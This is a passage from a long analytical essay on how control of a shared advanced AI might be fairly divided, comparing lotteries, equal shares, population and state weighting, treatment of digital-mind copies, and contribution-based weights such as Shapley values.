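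Several recent proposals would give everyone a share of AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested measuring the world's AI output in tokens, the pieces of text that language models read and write. In an example reported by Moneywise, he imagines AI systems producing 20 quintillion tokens a year. Twelve quintillion go to the ordinary market, and eight billion people share the other eight quintillion equally, receiving a billion each. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes a publicly funded "Token Floor" for Americans, a monthly allocation that each person could spend with any certified provider. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) say that OpenAI wants to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI, meaning an AI with roughly human-level general abilities, and that the future is safer if power is widely distributed.

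Other proposals divide ownership. Epoch AI, a research group, distinguishes two ways to do this. People could own capital themselves, such as shares in AI companies, or the government could own it through a sovereign wealth fund and distribute the dividends. If people can sell their shares, a few owners may end up with most of them again. Senator Bernie Sanders favours a fund. He would take half of the stock of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as a tax, and use the fund's voting shares and board seats to block decisions that the government considers harmful (Fortune, 2026).

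A billion tokens would let someone use an AI a great deal, but the developer would still decide what the AI refuses to do and how to train the next version. Weeks makes the related criticism in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net* that private schemes of this kind could replace democratic citizenship with dependence on companies. Sanders's fund would give the public some real control, but a shared vote still produces a single decision. If the public splits 70 to 30 on whether a company should release a dangerous model, the company either releases it or doesn't.

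Another way to divide control is by subject. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, has proposed that an AI should do what people would agree on wanting if they knew more and had thought longer. He calls this coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives an example in which people might all want the AI to save them from destruction but disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should protect them and let each person choose their own toppings. If two people want different juices and someone can bring only one kind, the article recommends looking for a juice they both like, and tossing a coin or something similar only if there isn't one.

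The same order seems sensible for a shared AI. People could direct it separately in their own affairs, look for compromises on the rest, and draw lots only on questions with no acceptable compromise. They could hold a separate draw for each of those questions. With a hundred questions of similar importance, a group with 30 per cent of the people would usually decide between 21 and 39 of them, whereas a single draw for control would give it all or none. Some decisions are indivisible, but that isn't a good reason to draw lots for control of all of them at once.

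### A sure share or a small chance of everything

Most people would rather be certain of power over one life, their own, than have a 10 per cent chance of power over ten lives and a 90 per cent chance of no power. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, use this example to illustrate their view that typical people value extra power less the more of it they have. Both options give a person power over one life on average, so someone who valued power in proportion to its extent would have no preference.

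An equal draw for control of a shared AI is the same gamble on a larger scale. Each of n people has a 1/n chance of power over n lives. Suppose, for illustration, that the value of power rises with the square root of the number of lives. Control of one's own life is then worth 1 and control of all n lives is worth √n, so a 1/n chance of controlling them all is worth 1/√n. That is about 0.32 with ten people and about 0.00001 with eight billion. Even before the draw, everyone would do better to trade their chance for secure control of their own life. In the rescue case, David can't trade his one-in-six chance of living for a sixth of a life.

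The example may have a different explanation, though. The one life is the person's own, and people may care about controlling it in a way that they don't care about controlling anyone else's. A better test of declining value would ask people to choose between certain power over one stranger and a 10 per cent chance of power over ten strangers, and many would presumably want neither. If this explains the preference for controlling one's own life, the preference supports guaranteeing everyone control of their own life, but it doesn't support any particular way of dividing the remaining power. Bostrom and colleagues recommend little more than such a guarantee. They want people to keep a decent degree of control over their lives and immediate circumstances, for example through a guaranteed amount of power or a set of inalienable rights.

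A man who wants the whole world to follow his religion may value even a one-in-eight-billion chance of deciding for everybody more than a secure private life. A draw for total control would appeal most to people like him, which is a good reason for everyone else to be wary of it.

A guaranteed minimum could also be cheap. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5 per cent of it would pay for an income of $40,000 a year for every person. In a world that rich, they think it matters much more that the powerful give something than how much they give. One way to ensure that they give something is to have many people with different values influence the future. The other is to make sure that whoever has most of the power is at least slightly generous. A draw for total control relies on the second way, so if one person in twenty would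 give the others nothing, it has a 5 per cent chance of leaving everyone but the winner with nothing.

They also observe that people who favour redistribution for unselfish reasons usually want less inequality, and would not be satisfied if a few of the poor changed places with the rich. A draw for control is open to the same criticism, because it gives everybody a chance of being at the top but leaves the gap between top and bottom as large as before.

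Dividing control has risks too. Bostrom and colleagues allow that preventing a catastrophe might require centralized control of a dangerous technology. But a central authority could control that technology and still leave people in charge of their own lives, so this is not a reason to give one randomly drawn person control of everything.

### When the winner can harm the losers

If David loses the draw, he dies of his illness, and the five people who get the drug do nothing further to him. The losers of a draw for control of a shared AI are affected by whatever the winner does with it. A generous winner might treat them almost as well as himself, but a hostile one could leave them much worse off than if nobody had controlled the AI.

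Thomas Cederborg raised this problem for a version of CEV in which people bargain over what the AI should do. Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note he added to Arbital in 2023. The bargaining comes from the parliamentary model, which Bostrom (2009) proposed in *Moral uncertainty* for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. This person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote as if each action's chance of winning were proportional to its votes, so a theory with 51 per cent of the delegates cannot simply ignore the others. The person then takes the action with the most votes, without having told the delegates that this is the rule.

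In the version for a shared AI, the delegates represent people. If they fail to agree, a random draw makes one of them dictator, so nobody will accept a deal that is worse for them than taking part in the draw.

Suppose that 1 per cent of people would use the AI to create Hell for everyone else. For the other 99 per cent, let the best possible future be worth 1, a future in which they get nothing be worth 0, and Hell be worth −100. Suppose too that if any of the 99 per cent wins, all of them get the best future. Their expected value from the draw is

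0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

The other 99 per cent would be better off with any deal worth more than −0.01 to them. One such deal, worth 0 to them, lets the hostile 1 per cent use every resource as they like, provided that they don't hurt anybody. Yudkowsky concludes that the 1 per cent can "steal the entire future".

Cederborg's objection concerns people who sincerely want others to suffer, whom Yudkowsky calls spoilants. A rule against making threats would not stop them, because they only have to vote for what they want.

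More generally, suppose the hostile group makes up a share h of the population, and its favourite future is H times as bad for everyone else as the best future is good. The draw is then worth 1 − h(1 + H) to the others, so the group can demand at most h(1 + H) of the value of the future.

| Hostile group | Demand if H is 0 | Demand if H is 10 | Demand if H is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 person in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.11% | 1.01% |
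| 1 person in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 10.1% |
| 1 person in 100 | 1% | 11% | everything |

When H is 0, a hostile group that wins only leaves the others with nothing, as in a rescue. The group can then demand no more of the future than its share of the population, which is how proportional chances should work. When H is 100, the same chances let it demand 101 times its share, or the whole future if that is less.

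The figures are only illustrative, and the result depends on the worst future being much worse than the best is good. If H is 1, the draw has negative value for everyone else only when more than half the population is hostile. But the calculation favours the draw by assuming that the 99 per cent all want the same future. If the winner's favourite future were worth only 0.5 to the rest of them on average, the draw would be worth 0.495 − 1, or −0.505.

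The hostile group would also not necessarily get all that it could demand. Suppose it would be as happy to control all the resources peacefully as to create Hell. The draw is then worth 0.01 to the group and −0.01 to everyone else, a total of 0, while dividing the resources peacefully gives a total of 1. If the group can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it gets everything, so "the entire future" is an upper limit. If the two sides share the gain from avoiding the draw equally, the group gets 51 per cent. If they share it in proportion to their numbers, which maximizes the product of every individual's gain, the group gets 2 per cent. Even 2 per cent is twice the group's share of the population, and this figure rises to 11 per cent if H is 1,000.

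This raises a difficulty for one of the main arguments for proportional chances. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) recommend them for giving delegates reason to make concessions even to small minorities, which they think discourages votes for extreme options. They distinguish their method from choosing a random dictator, since delegates bargain first and may all vote for a compromise. They may well be right that hardly anyone would finally vote for Hell. But the hostile delegates would give it up only in return for concessions, and the worse Hell is for the other delegates, the more they will concede to avoid it.

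Newberry and Ord also say that a moral theory cannot gain influence just by treating more decisions as having high stakes, because its number of delegates is fixed. This limit does not stop the hostile group, whose influence depends on how much everyone else has to lose.

### Limits and other starting points

Yudkowsky agrees with Cederborg that bargaining should not start from a random draw. In Bostrom's version, the delegates believe in the draw, but the AI follows the option with the most votes. This would solve only part of the problem, because the delegates would still make concessions to avoid Hell, even though the AI would never create it. Newberry and Ord note that members of a real parliament would see through the deception, at least after a while.

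Dividing control doesn't solve the problem on its own either. Yudkowsky assumes that a hostile person can do a hundred times as much harm as a friendly person can do good with the same resources. If each person received an equal share, the hostile 1 per cent would spend theirs on harm, and everyone else would again get 0.99 − 1, or −0.01. The harm would be certain instead of unlikely, though less severe.

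Limiting what people may do with their power is more effective. The table compares what the hostile 1 per cent could obtain from five starting points, with H at 100. The last column assumes that the two sides share any gain in proportion to their numbers.

| What happens if bargaining fails | Value to everyone else | Most the 1% can demand | What the 1% get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw, no limits | −0.01 | everything | 2% |
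| Equal shares, no limits | −0.01 | everything | 2% |
| Nobody may use the AI | 0 | almost everything | 1% |
| Random draw, no harming others | 0.99 | 1% | 1% |
| Equal shares, no harming others | 0.99 | 1% | 1% |

If using the AI requires unanimous agreement, no group has to fear a hostile winner. But any group, however small, can then withhold its agreement until it gets almost everything, even if it has no wish to hurt anyone. A group's size would matter only if the bargaining rules took it into account.

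Chances and shares stay proportional when harm is forbidden. The hostile group still has a 1 per cent chance in the draw, but it can't choose the option it most wanted. Wanting other people to suffer gives nobody a claim to their suffering, so a proportional lottery need not include a chance of it, even though the group might complain that the limit treats its wishes unequally. Once harm is ruled out, the draw and the equal shares have the same expected value in the table, and the declining value of power is a reason to prefer equal shares.

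The limit has to be very reliable. If a hostile winner had a 10 per cent chance of getting around it, the draw would be worth 0.99 − 0.1, or 0.89, to everyone else, and the 1 per cent could demand 11 per cent of the future. To keep their demands to 2 per cent, the limit would have to hold 99 times out of 100. The AI would also have to enforce the limit against its own controller, so the people who designed the limit would have a kind of power that the draw didn't allocate.

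They would also have to decide what counts as harm. The simplest rule would count people's wishes only about their own lives. That would exclude spoilants, but also people who want to protect animals. One advantage of the parliamentary model, according to Arbital, is that a small group with strong feelings could prevent cruelty to animals, since most people would gain little from it. A rule against serious harm would keep this advantage, though people would argue about where serious harm begins.

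Instead of using the definition, the organizers might remove an option from the draw if at least 95 per cent of people voted that it was worse than having no shared AI. This would exclude the Hell that 1 per cent want. A peaceful group with 6 per cent of the population would certainly keep its proportional chance, because the others could not reach 95 per cent without its votes. A peaceful group with 4 per cent would keep its chance only if some of the others tolerated its plans. The threshold would also protect a hostile group of 6 per cent, and everyone else's expected value would then be 0.94 − 6, or −5.06.

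## Population and equal personhood as weights for control of an AI

Even if a rule reliably stops whoever controls a shared AI from harming others, people still have to decide how large each chance or share of control should be. One standard, population, gives groups such as countries or religions chances in proportion to their number of members. Another, equal personhood, gives each of n individuals a 1/n chance. The two can look like the same rule, because a group with 30 per cent of the people has a 30 per cent chance of winning under the first and a 30 per cent chance that one of its members wins under the second.

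Weighting groups by population and drawing among individuals give the same results when everyone in a group wants the same thing. The results can differ if a group is divided. If a bloc with 70 per cent of the people splits 60 to 40 between policies A and B and acts by majority, population weighting gives A the bloc's full 70 per cent chance. In a draw among individuals, the bloc's members contribute a 42 per cent chance for A and a 28 per cent chance for B. If everyone outside the bloc also prefers B, 58 per cent of all people want B, but population weighting gives it only a 30 per cent chance.

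This problem doesn't arise in the drug case, where the five can pool their baseline chances because all of them will live if their group wins. But the 40 per cent of the bloc who prefer B gain nothing from pooling, since their baseline chances go towards a policy they oppose. Kamm's derivation therefore supports pooling only among people who want the same outcome, which is how a draw among individuals pools their chances.

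Under population weighting, the result also depends on where the boundaries between groups lie.

| How people are grouped | Chance of A | Chance of B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in one group | 0 | 100% |
| Blocs of 70 and 30 per cent | 70% | 30% |
| The larger bloc divides into supporters of A and of B | 42% | 58% |
| Each person separately | 42% | 58% |

Everyone's preferences are the same in every row. Population weighting is majority rule when there is a single group, and a random ballot when each person is a separate group. The larger bloc could also match the odds of the individual draw without breaking up, by holding its own random ballot if it won, since 0.7 × 0.6 is 42 per cent.

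If the bloc's minority agreed to accept majority decisions, as citizens of a democracy arguably do on national questions, they have less to complain about. But the people outside the bloc made no such agreement, and they lose too, because B's chance falls from 58 per cent to 30.

### Rulers whom nobody chose

Majority rule at least gives the bloc's members a vote, which weighting countries by population need not do. Suppose a country has 1.6 billion of the world's eight billion people and a ruler whom none of them chose. Population weighting gives the country a one-in-five chance of controlling the AI, and the ruler would decide how to use that control. In a draw among individuals, he would have one chance in eight billion, and the people he rules would have a one-in-five chance between them.

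This worry came up in 2026 in discussions of how the United States and China might develop advanced AI together. If each government received a share of the future in proportion to its population and could do as it liked with that share, a dictator might gain permanent power over vast numbers of people not yet born.

Companies raise a similar problem, because any weight given to a group goes in practice to whoever runs it. According to *AGI and World Government*, by the research group Forethought, a general AI built by a private company will by default follow either the chief executive or the company's governance. Even in the second case, the largest shareholders would hold the power, and they probably represent a small fraction of society.

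Giving chances directly to citizens avoids this only if they can use them freely. A ruler who could dictate the choices of half his citizens would still have a one-in-ten chance. Drawing a secret, unsigned ballot protects citizens better than publicly drawing a person to be the controller, because a ruler who knows the winner's name may be able to threaten the winner's family.

People might also sell their chances. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) recommends, rather than predicts, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. In the epilogue, everyone receives tickets to resources in space. One reader put each person's allotment at about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, and doubted that there was enough money on Earth to buy more than a small minority of the tickets. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* takes the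 danger more seriously and recommends banning sales. It cites Russia in the 1990s, where citizens received shares in state companies and largely sold them cheaply, and a few people had control within a decade.

The case for banning ticket sales is stronger when the prize is control of an AI that governs everyone, though the reader may be right about the price of galaxies. Selling a chance of control gives the buyer more power over everyone else, whereas selling a galaxy mainly affects the seller.

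### One chance per state

States could instead have equal chances, just as they have equal votes in the United Nations General Assembly. Each of the 193 members would have a chance of about 0.5 per cent. A country of 10,000 people would have the same chance as a country of 1.4 billion, so each of its citizens would count 140,000 times as much.

The best argument for giving every country an equal chance is that a small country's government may refuse to sign a treaty that gives it almost no say. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* lists tighter limits on any single country's power and greater legitimacy among the advantages of an international project over a purely American one. Neither advantage requires equal chances, though. A small country's fear of domination is a good reason to guarantee its independence, but that doesn't require giving it an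 equal chance to run everyone else's affairs. Equal chances would also reward countries for splitting up, since a country that split into ten would get ten chances.

In the 1940s, the British scientist Lionel Penrose proposed a well-known compromise in which a country's voting power in an international assembly would be proportional to the square root of its population. The table applies the three rules to five states with 100 million people in total.

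| State's population | Proportional to population | Square root | One chance per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 64% | 44% | 20% |
| 25 million | 25% | 28% | 20% |
| 9 million | 9% | 17% | 20% |
| 1 million | 1% | 6% | 20% |
| 1 million | 1% | 6% | 20% |

Penrose's rule is designed for countries that instruct their delegates by majority vote. If N citizens vote independently and each is equally likely to vote either way, a citizen's chance of breaking a tie is about 0.8/√N. In a country with a hundred times as many people, that chance is a tenth as large. The larger country's delegate therefore needs ten times as much power in the assembly for citizens of both countries to have equal influence.

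In a random ballot, a vote can decide the outcome without breaking a tie. If the organizers draw a country and then one of its citizens, each citizen's chance is the country's chance divided by its population. For all citizens to have an equal chance, a country with a hundred times as many people needs a hundred times the chance. Square-root weights would give it only ten times the chance, so each of its citizens would have a tenth of the chance of a citizen of the smaller country.

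Equal personhood would again require chances proportional to the square root of population if the organizers drew a country and its citizens then decided by majority, each voting independently. But people in the same country share news, interests and often a religion, so their votes are not independent. If they all agree, the country is a single group with one aim, and equal personhood again requires a chance proportional to its population.

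### Why include everyone

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's proposal for what an AI should do, gives every living person equal weight. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) says the programmers are "ordinary shmucks" who do not deserve a larger vote than anyone else.

Yudkowsky imagines a man called Dennis who thinks it would be fair for him to own the world. Yudkowsky replies that anyone may advise him on what the AI should do, but he will delete the adviser's name from the advice. Other people cannot replace Dennis's name with theirs, so the best general advice they can give is to ignore such demands.

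Yudkowsky makes a similar point by imagining terrorists who are careful enough to build a safe AI and afraid of getting its aims wrong. They ask what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew who was building one. They would like him to consult only Muslims, but he would never agree, so they would advise him to include the whole world. Yudkowsky, in turn, asks what advice he would give the terrorists and follows it himself.

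These arguments rule out plans that favour someone by name, but they allow several unequal rules that name nobody, such as "give people weight in proportion to their wealth" and "give each state one chance". A rich man could recommend the first rule without naming himself and still gain an advantage.

Yudkowsky also wants to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the AI. On Arbital, he describes including everyone as a Schelling point, meaning an option people can settle on because it stands out. If Alice asks Carol and Dennis to support an AI that follows her wishes instead of Bob's, they have no reason to agree unless her wishes are closer to theirs. They may as well all insist that the AI include everyone. The rule is also simple, which gives people less to argue about than a more complicated rule would, and anyone can check whether the programmers have followed it.

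A commenter on the same page doubts that equal weight stands out so clearly. Someone rich might propose weighting people by their present influence, someone old-fashioned might include everyone who has ever lived, and someone with many children might include future generations. The commenter adds that if the aim is to prevent conflict, the natural approach is to give each person enough influence to keep them in the agreement. Equal weights would drastically reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, the people best placed to leave it.

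Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, also see that powerful parties with good alternatives may not accept giving everyone equal say. But weights that follow bargaining power come dangerously close to "might makes right", and they offer no guidance to people who want to help the vulnerable whether or not the vulnerable can bargain.

Whether equal shares are easy to agree on therefore depends on who has to agree. It is hard to think of a simpler rule for eight billion people choosing together, but a few governments and companies may find it hard to accept. Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population, so they would have about 4 per cent of the chances even if American companies had built the AI. The Schelling-point argument works best if people can agree on equal shares before anyone knows who will be in the lead.

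Equal inclusion in CEV also differs from an equal chance in a draw. Yudkowsky says a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might counter a weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent. In a random ballot, the 10 per cent would have a one-in-ten chance of deciding the outcome, however strongly they felt. CEV could protect them much better on the questions they care about most, but it guarantees them nothing. Yudkowsky accepts that if 80 per cent of people formed one coherent group, they might vote to exclude the other 20 per cent from then on. Under the random ballot, the 20 per cent would have a one-in-five chance of deciding that question.

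### Who counts as a person

"One person, one chance" requires agreement on who counts as a person. Whether children count matters because about three in ten people are under 18. Suppose two countries each have 100 million people, but children make up half of the first country's population and a fifth of the second's. Each country has a 50 per cent chance if everyone counts, but if only adults count, the first has about 38 per cent and the second about 62 per cent.

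Arbital includes very young children and members of remote tribes who have never heard of AI. They will live in the future that the AI shapes, their relatives might take offence if the programmers left them out, and ignoring powerless living people seems nasty. These are good reasons to consider children's interests, but a baby who wins a draw cannot direct an AI. If parents use their children's chances, a couple with three children has five chances and a childless couple has two. Holding the chances in trust until the children grow up would be fairer, but this works only if there are later draws.

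Yudkowsky suggests that if an AI worked out an infant's wishes without reference to anyone else's, it might find that the infant has no wish to become an adult human. This is one reason he wants the AI to consider humanity's wishes together instead of carrying out each person's separately.

Including the dead or the unborn on equal terms would leave the living with little chance of winning. Perhaps a hundred billion people have ever lived, so people alive today would have less than a tenth of the chances. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that the resources within humanity's reach could support something like 10³⁵ human lives. If they all counted, everyone alive now would together have about one chance in 10²⁵. A draw among the unborn is also impossible to hold, because who will exist depends on who wins it. Someone alive would have to act for them, and different trustees would want very different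 things.

Yudkowsky lets the living decide what they owe the dead. The AI could include the physicist Leo Szilard if most people, on reflection, wanted it to, and otherwise he would not be alive to object to being left out.

Arbital gives three reasons for excluding animals. Programmers who include mammals might make a mistake that people would later want to undo. The animals' extrapolated wishes might be bizarre or cruel. And people who care about animals can use their own influence to protect them, which is fairer to people who don't. Yudkowsky admits that the first two reasons would equally justify programmers in excluding the rest of humanity. He relies on the third, and adds that animals are not supporting the project and will not get angry if it leaves them out.

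This is hard to reconcile with what he says about infants, who also cannot support the project or protest about it. He includes them because it would be wrong to ignore the powerless, and someone who thinks animals matter can give the same reason for including animals. But animals mostly need protection, which a chance of control would not provide. They could not use control if they won it, so a rule against serious cruelty would help them far more.

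Some digital minds would be able to use a lottery ticket. Shulman and Bostrom think that AI systems with conscious experiences, desires and the ability to make their own decisions could matter at least as much as people do. Giving every system with preferences an equal say would be absurd, because a digital thermostat might then count as much as a complex mind. But weighting minds by their psychological abilities could leave people with too little say, since some digital minds might have far greater abilities than humans. Equal personhood avoids both results by setting a threshold and treating everyone above it alike. However, the threshold has to be defensible, and a large enough number of digital minds above it could still hold most of the tickets.

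### Making copies to win

Suppose ten digital minds in a population of 100 persons make 90 copies of themselves. If every copy counts, the group now has 100 of the 190 persons, and its chance rises from 10 per cent to about 53 per cent. The chance of each person outside the group falls from 1 per cent to about 0.53 per cent, although they have done nothing.

A high birth rate can also change a group's share of the population, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, but only over generations. Software can reproduce much faster. If a single digital mind and its copies doubled in number daily, there would be more than eight billion of them after 33 days, provided they had enough computers to run on.

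With proportional chances, every copy helps the group, and the first raises its chance from 10 to 10.9 per cent. Under majority rule, if the other 90 persons always voted together, the first 80 copies would gain the group nothing, but the 81st would give it complete control. A random ballot therefore makes copying less catastrophic than majority rule does, but it gives a small group that could never become a majority more reason to copy.

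One response is to deny that a copy is a separate person. Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice. When a commenter on *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* objected that people could clone themselves to gain a larger share of space, the reply was to count all the clones as one entity.

This rule works for identical copies that have just started running. After a year of different experiences, though, two copies may disagree and have separate friends and plans. A group could also avoid the rule by making small changes to each copy. Bostrom and colleagues expect that minds might build surrogates that are cheaper to run than themselves, share their political preferences, and barely meet the requirements for a vote.

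Copies of a mind do sometimes seem to count separately. If a rescuer had to choose between a computer running ten copies, each of which now has a life of its own, and a computer running one, each of the ten would stand to lose as much as the one. Their claims to rescue don't depend on why someone created them. A share of control is different, because if creating voters brings power, people will create them to get it.

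### Three ways to respond

Bostrom and colleagues argue that once some digital minds have equal votes, a democracy must deny equal votes to some persons, restrict the creation of new ones, or accept that voting power will go to whoever is able and willing to pay for copies. The same choices arise when persons get chances in a lottery instead of votes.

Counting each copy as a person formally preserves equal personhood, since every mind has the same chance. But a rich group can buy as many chances as it likes by making copies, so the weights end up depending on wealth. Much of the spending would also be wasted. Suppose control is worth V to each of two equally rich groups, and their chances depend only on how much they spend on copies. A group that spends x while its rival spends y can expect to gain Vx/(x + y) − x. Each does best to spend V/4 if the other does the same. Their chances are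 then equal, but together they have spent half of what control is worth.

Restricting the creation of new minds preserves equality among everyone who exists. Bostrom and colleagues mention that a society could require anyone who creates a mind to set aside enough money to give it a decent life. That would protect the new mind from poverty, but it would also let the rich buy extra votes. To protect the draw, the society would also have to limit how many minds are created. Whoever issued permits to create them would then have considerable power over future draws, and a single country that ignored the limit could overwhelm all the others.

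The remaining option gives up equal votes. Its simplest form gives a chance only to minds registered before the copying began. This is easy to enforce and might be acceptable for a single draw, but if draws continue, it permanently excludes minds that may be like human beings in every way that matters.

Bostrom and colleagues describe a milder version in which everyone in an initial population starts with one vote. When a voter creates a new person, whether a digital copy or a biological child, the two share the voter's existing vote, so the total for each "clan" stays the same. They also discuss the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion to give faster minds more votes, which would stop a group from gaining power by running many slow, cheap copies. The table shows how each rule affects the group of ten, assuming that the group divides its votes equally among all its members under the third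 rule and runs its copies at a hundredth of normal speed under the last.

| Rule | Group's chance | Each original in the group | Each copy | Each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every copy counts | 53% | 0.53% | 0.53% | 0.53% |
| Copies do not count | 10% | 1% | 0 | 1% |
| Votes divided among descendants | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Votes weighted by speed | 10.8% | 0.99% | 0.01% | 0.99% |

Weighting by speed gives a good result in the table only because the copies are slow. Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds could run thousands of times faster than human ones. Ten minds running a thousand times faster than the other 90 persons would have more than 99 per cent of the votes without making any copies. Bostrom and colleagues also object that the rule favours minds that can afford fast computers or whose jobs require them.

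Dividing votes removes the incentive to copy and protects outsiders completely. But it treats clans, rather than persons, equally. If two parents pass on both their votes, an only child inherits two votes, while each of three siblings inherits two thirds of a vote, so the only child counts three times as much. Later generations could magnify the difference. Someone with a small fraction of a vote could fairly complain that its size depends on how many children their ancestors had, much as a citizen under an unelected ruler can complain that his country's weight does nothing for him.

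This may still be the least bad of these rules for control of an AI, because it lets people create new minds without taking power from everyone else. It is much harder to justify outside control. A copy with a tenth of a vote can suffer as much as its original, so its claim not to be harmed should count in full.

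## Contribution and affectedness as weights for control of an AI

Weights based on population or equal personhood don't reflect what people did to create a shared AI or how much it will affect them. A company that spent a hundred billion dollars on one may think it should have more say than people who spent nothing. People who stand to lose their work to the AI may think they should have more say too. A weighted lottery could satisfy either demand by making each person's chance of control proportional to their contribution or to their stake in the result.

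### What contributors can claim

People usually control what they build, and many would say they deserve to. If Ann did three quarters of the work on a barn and Bryant did the rest, a lottery weighted by the strength of their claims, like Broome's, would give Ann a 3/4 chance of deciding how to use the barn.

Another argument for weighting control by contribution is that it gives investors and engineers a reason to join a common project. Without that weighting, they may do better to build a separate AI that they control outright.

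People who dislike upheaval have a further reason to favour contributors. Bostrom and colleagues distinguish two changes that advanced AI could bring: concentration, in which wealth and influence become more unequal, and permutation, in which wealth and influence depend less on what people had before. An equal draw for control of a shared AI would bring extreme forms of both, because a random person would end up with everything. Weighting the draw by contribution would reduce the permutation, since the biggest contributors are mostly rich or powerful already, but the winner would still have all the control.

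### Measuring a contribution

Training a large AI model takes engineers, money for computer chips, and an enormous amount of text that other people wrote. Suppose a funder, a team of engineers and the writers can together create an AI worth 90 units. The funder and the engineers could make one worth 60 using only books that are out of copyright. The engineers and the writers could make a small one worth 30 without the funder. None of the three can make one alone, and neither can the funder and the writers together.

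The AI would be worth 60 less without the funder, 90 less without the engineers, and 30 less without the writers. These losses add up to 180, twice what the AI is worth, so the three parties cannot each take credit for all the value that would be lost without them.

The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution in 1953. If the parties join the project one at a time, each can be credited with the value it adds on joining. A party's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order of joining.

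| Order of joining | Funder adds | Engineers add | Writers add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder, engineers, writers | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| Funder, writers, engineers | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Engineers, funder, writers | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| Engineers, writers, funder | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| Writers, funder, engineers | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Writers, engineers, funder | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Average | 30 | 45 | 15 |

If chances of control followed these averages, the funder would have a 1/3 chance, the engineers 1/2 and the writers 1/6.

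The Shapley value is easy to calculate, but most of the inputs are guesses about AI systems that nobody built. The result also depends on factors that seem to have little to do with desert. Suppose that a second team of engineers could have done the job equally well. Its existence adds nothing to the AI, but it lowers the two teams' combined share to 33 per cent and raises the funder's to 44 per cent and the writers' to 22 per cent. The first team worked just as hard whether or not the second existed, so in this respect the Shapley value measures something closer to bargaining power than to desert.

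The writers' share also depends on whether they count as one party or as millions. If each writer counts separately and a tenth of their text would have been enough, their total share falls from 17 per cent to about 3. This is because nine times out of ten the engineers join after enough text has arrived, and so get the credit for using it. The writers could get back to 17 per cent by forming a union that counts as one party.

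At the other extreme, if each of n parties could have stopped the project, nobody adds anything until the last one joins. Each is equally likely to be last, so each has a share of 1/n. A ruling in the Babylonian Talmud fits this result. Two people put 200 and 100 towards an ox. If they slaughter it, they divide the profit in proportion to what they paid, but if they plough with it, they divide the profit equally. A ploughing ox has to be whole, so neither partner's money would have been useful without the other's.

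A shared AI may be more like the ploughing ox than it first appears. In an example on Arbital, Fred funds a project, Grace works on it and Evelyn decides not to oppose it, and all three count as its sponsors. If not opposing a project counts as contributing to it, then any government that could have shut the project down but didn't has also contributed, and perhaps so have the citizens who could have demanded a shutdown but didn't.

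Arbital also mentions weighting contributors by what they actually did, by what they could reasonably have expected to achieve, or by how much they did out of what they could have done. These can give very different answers. Suppose a millionaire with $100 million gives a project $1 million, and a teacher gives her entire savings of $10,000. The millionaire gave a hundred times as much money, but the teacher gave a hundred times as much as a share of what she could have given. If two research teams try equally promising methods and only one method works, the teams contributed equally in expectation, but one of them achieved nothing.

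### Pay, races and vetoes

Even if contributions could be measured perfectly, it isn't obvious that they should earn control. An architect who designs a parliament building gets a fee, and nobody thinks she should also get seats in the parliament. Contributors to a shared AI could likewise be paid without getting control of it, the funder through profits, the engineers through wages and the writers through royalties. The barn is different because Ann and Bryant's decisions about it hardly affect anyone else, whereas whoever controls the AI makes decisions for people who had no part in building it.

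Paying contributors would also answer most of the argument from incentives. Pay would not attract contributors who care mainly about how people use the AI, but a promise to limit its use might.

Control is a dangerous reward in any case, because it encourages developers to race. Bostrom and colleagues worry that developers competing to be first would invest less in safety research and be less willing to wait for ways of controlling the AI to be installed and tested. Suppose two companies each have 50 researchers working on what AI can do and 50 on safety, and each company's chance of control is its share of all the researchers in the first group. If one company moves 25 people from safety to the first group, its chance rises from 50 per cent to 60. If the other company does the same, both are back at 50 per cent with half as much safety research.

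Organizers could also count safety work as a contribution, but its value lies in the disasters it prevented, which are even harder to estimate than AI systems that nobody built.

On Arbital, Yudkowsky gives contributors a more limited role. He considers the possibility that 90 per cent of humanity would, even on reflection, support a world in which they had rights but could own and hurt artificial people. He suggests a four-step check.

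1. The AI works out what everyone would want, as in ordinary CEV.
2. It works out what the contributors would want, weighted by contribution, and lets them accept or reject the first result without amending it.
3. If they reject it, the AI starts again with everyone, but leaves out any part of a person that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had the power to.
4. The contributors vote again, and if they still object, the AI shuts down safely.

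The contributors may reject a result only because they find it too horrible to allow, not because they hope to get something better. Without this condition, a small group could use its veto to hold out for almost everything. An AI could perhaps remove such calculations from the wishes it extrapolates, but real investors and engineers with a veto would be free to bargain.

A veto of this kind suits contributors better than extra chances do. Someone who helped build an AI could have refused to build it, so she can reasonably refuse to let others use it for atrocities, but this does not give her a right to direct it. Yudkowsky's reasons for including everyone in CEV are fairness and avoiding a fight over the AI. Both also count against a lottery weighted by contribution, which would give a small child no chance.

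### Consulting a wise few

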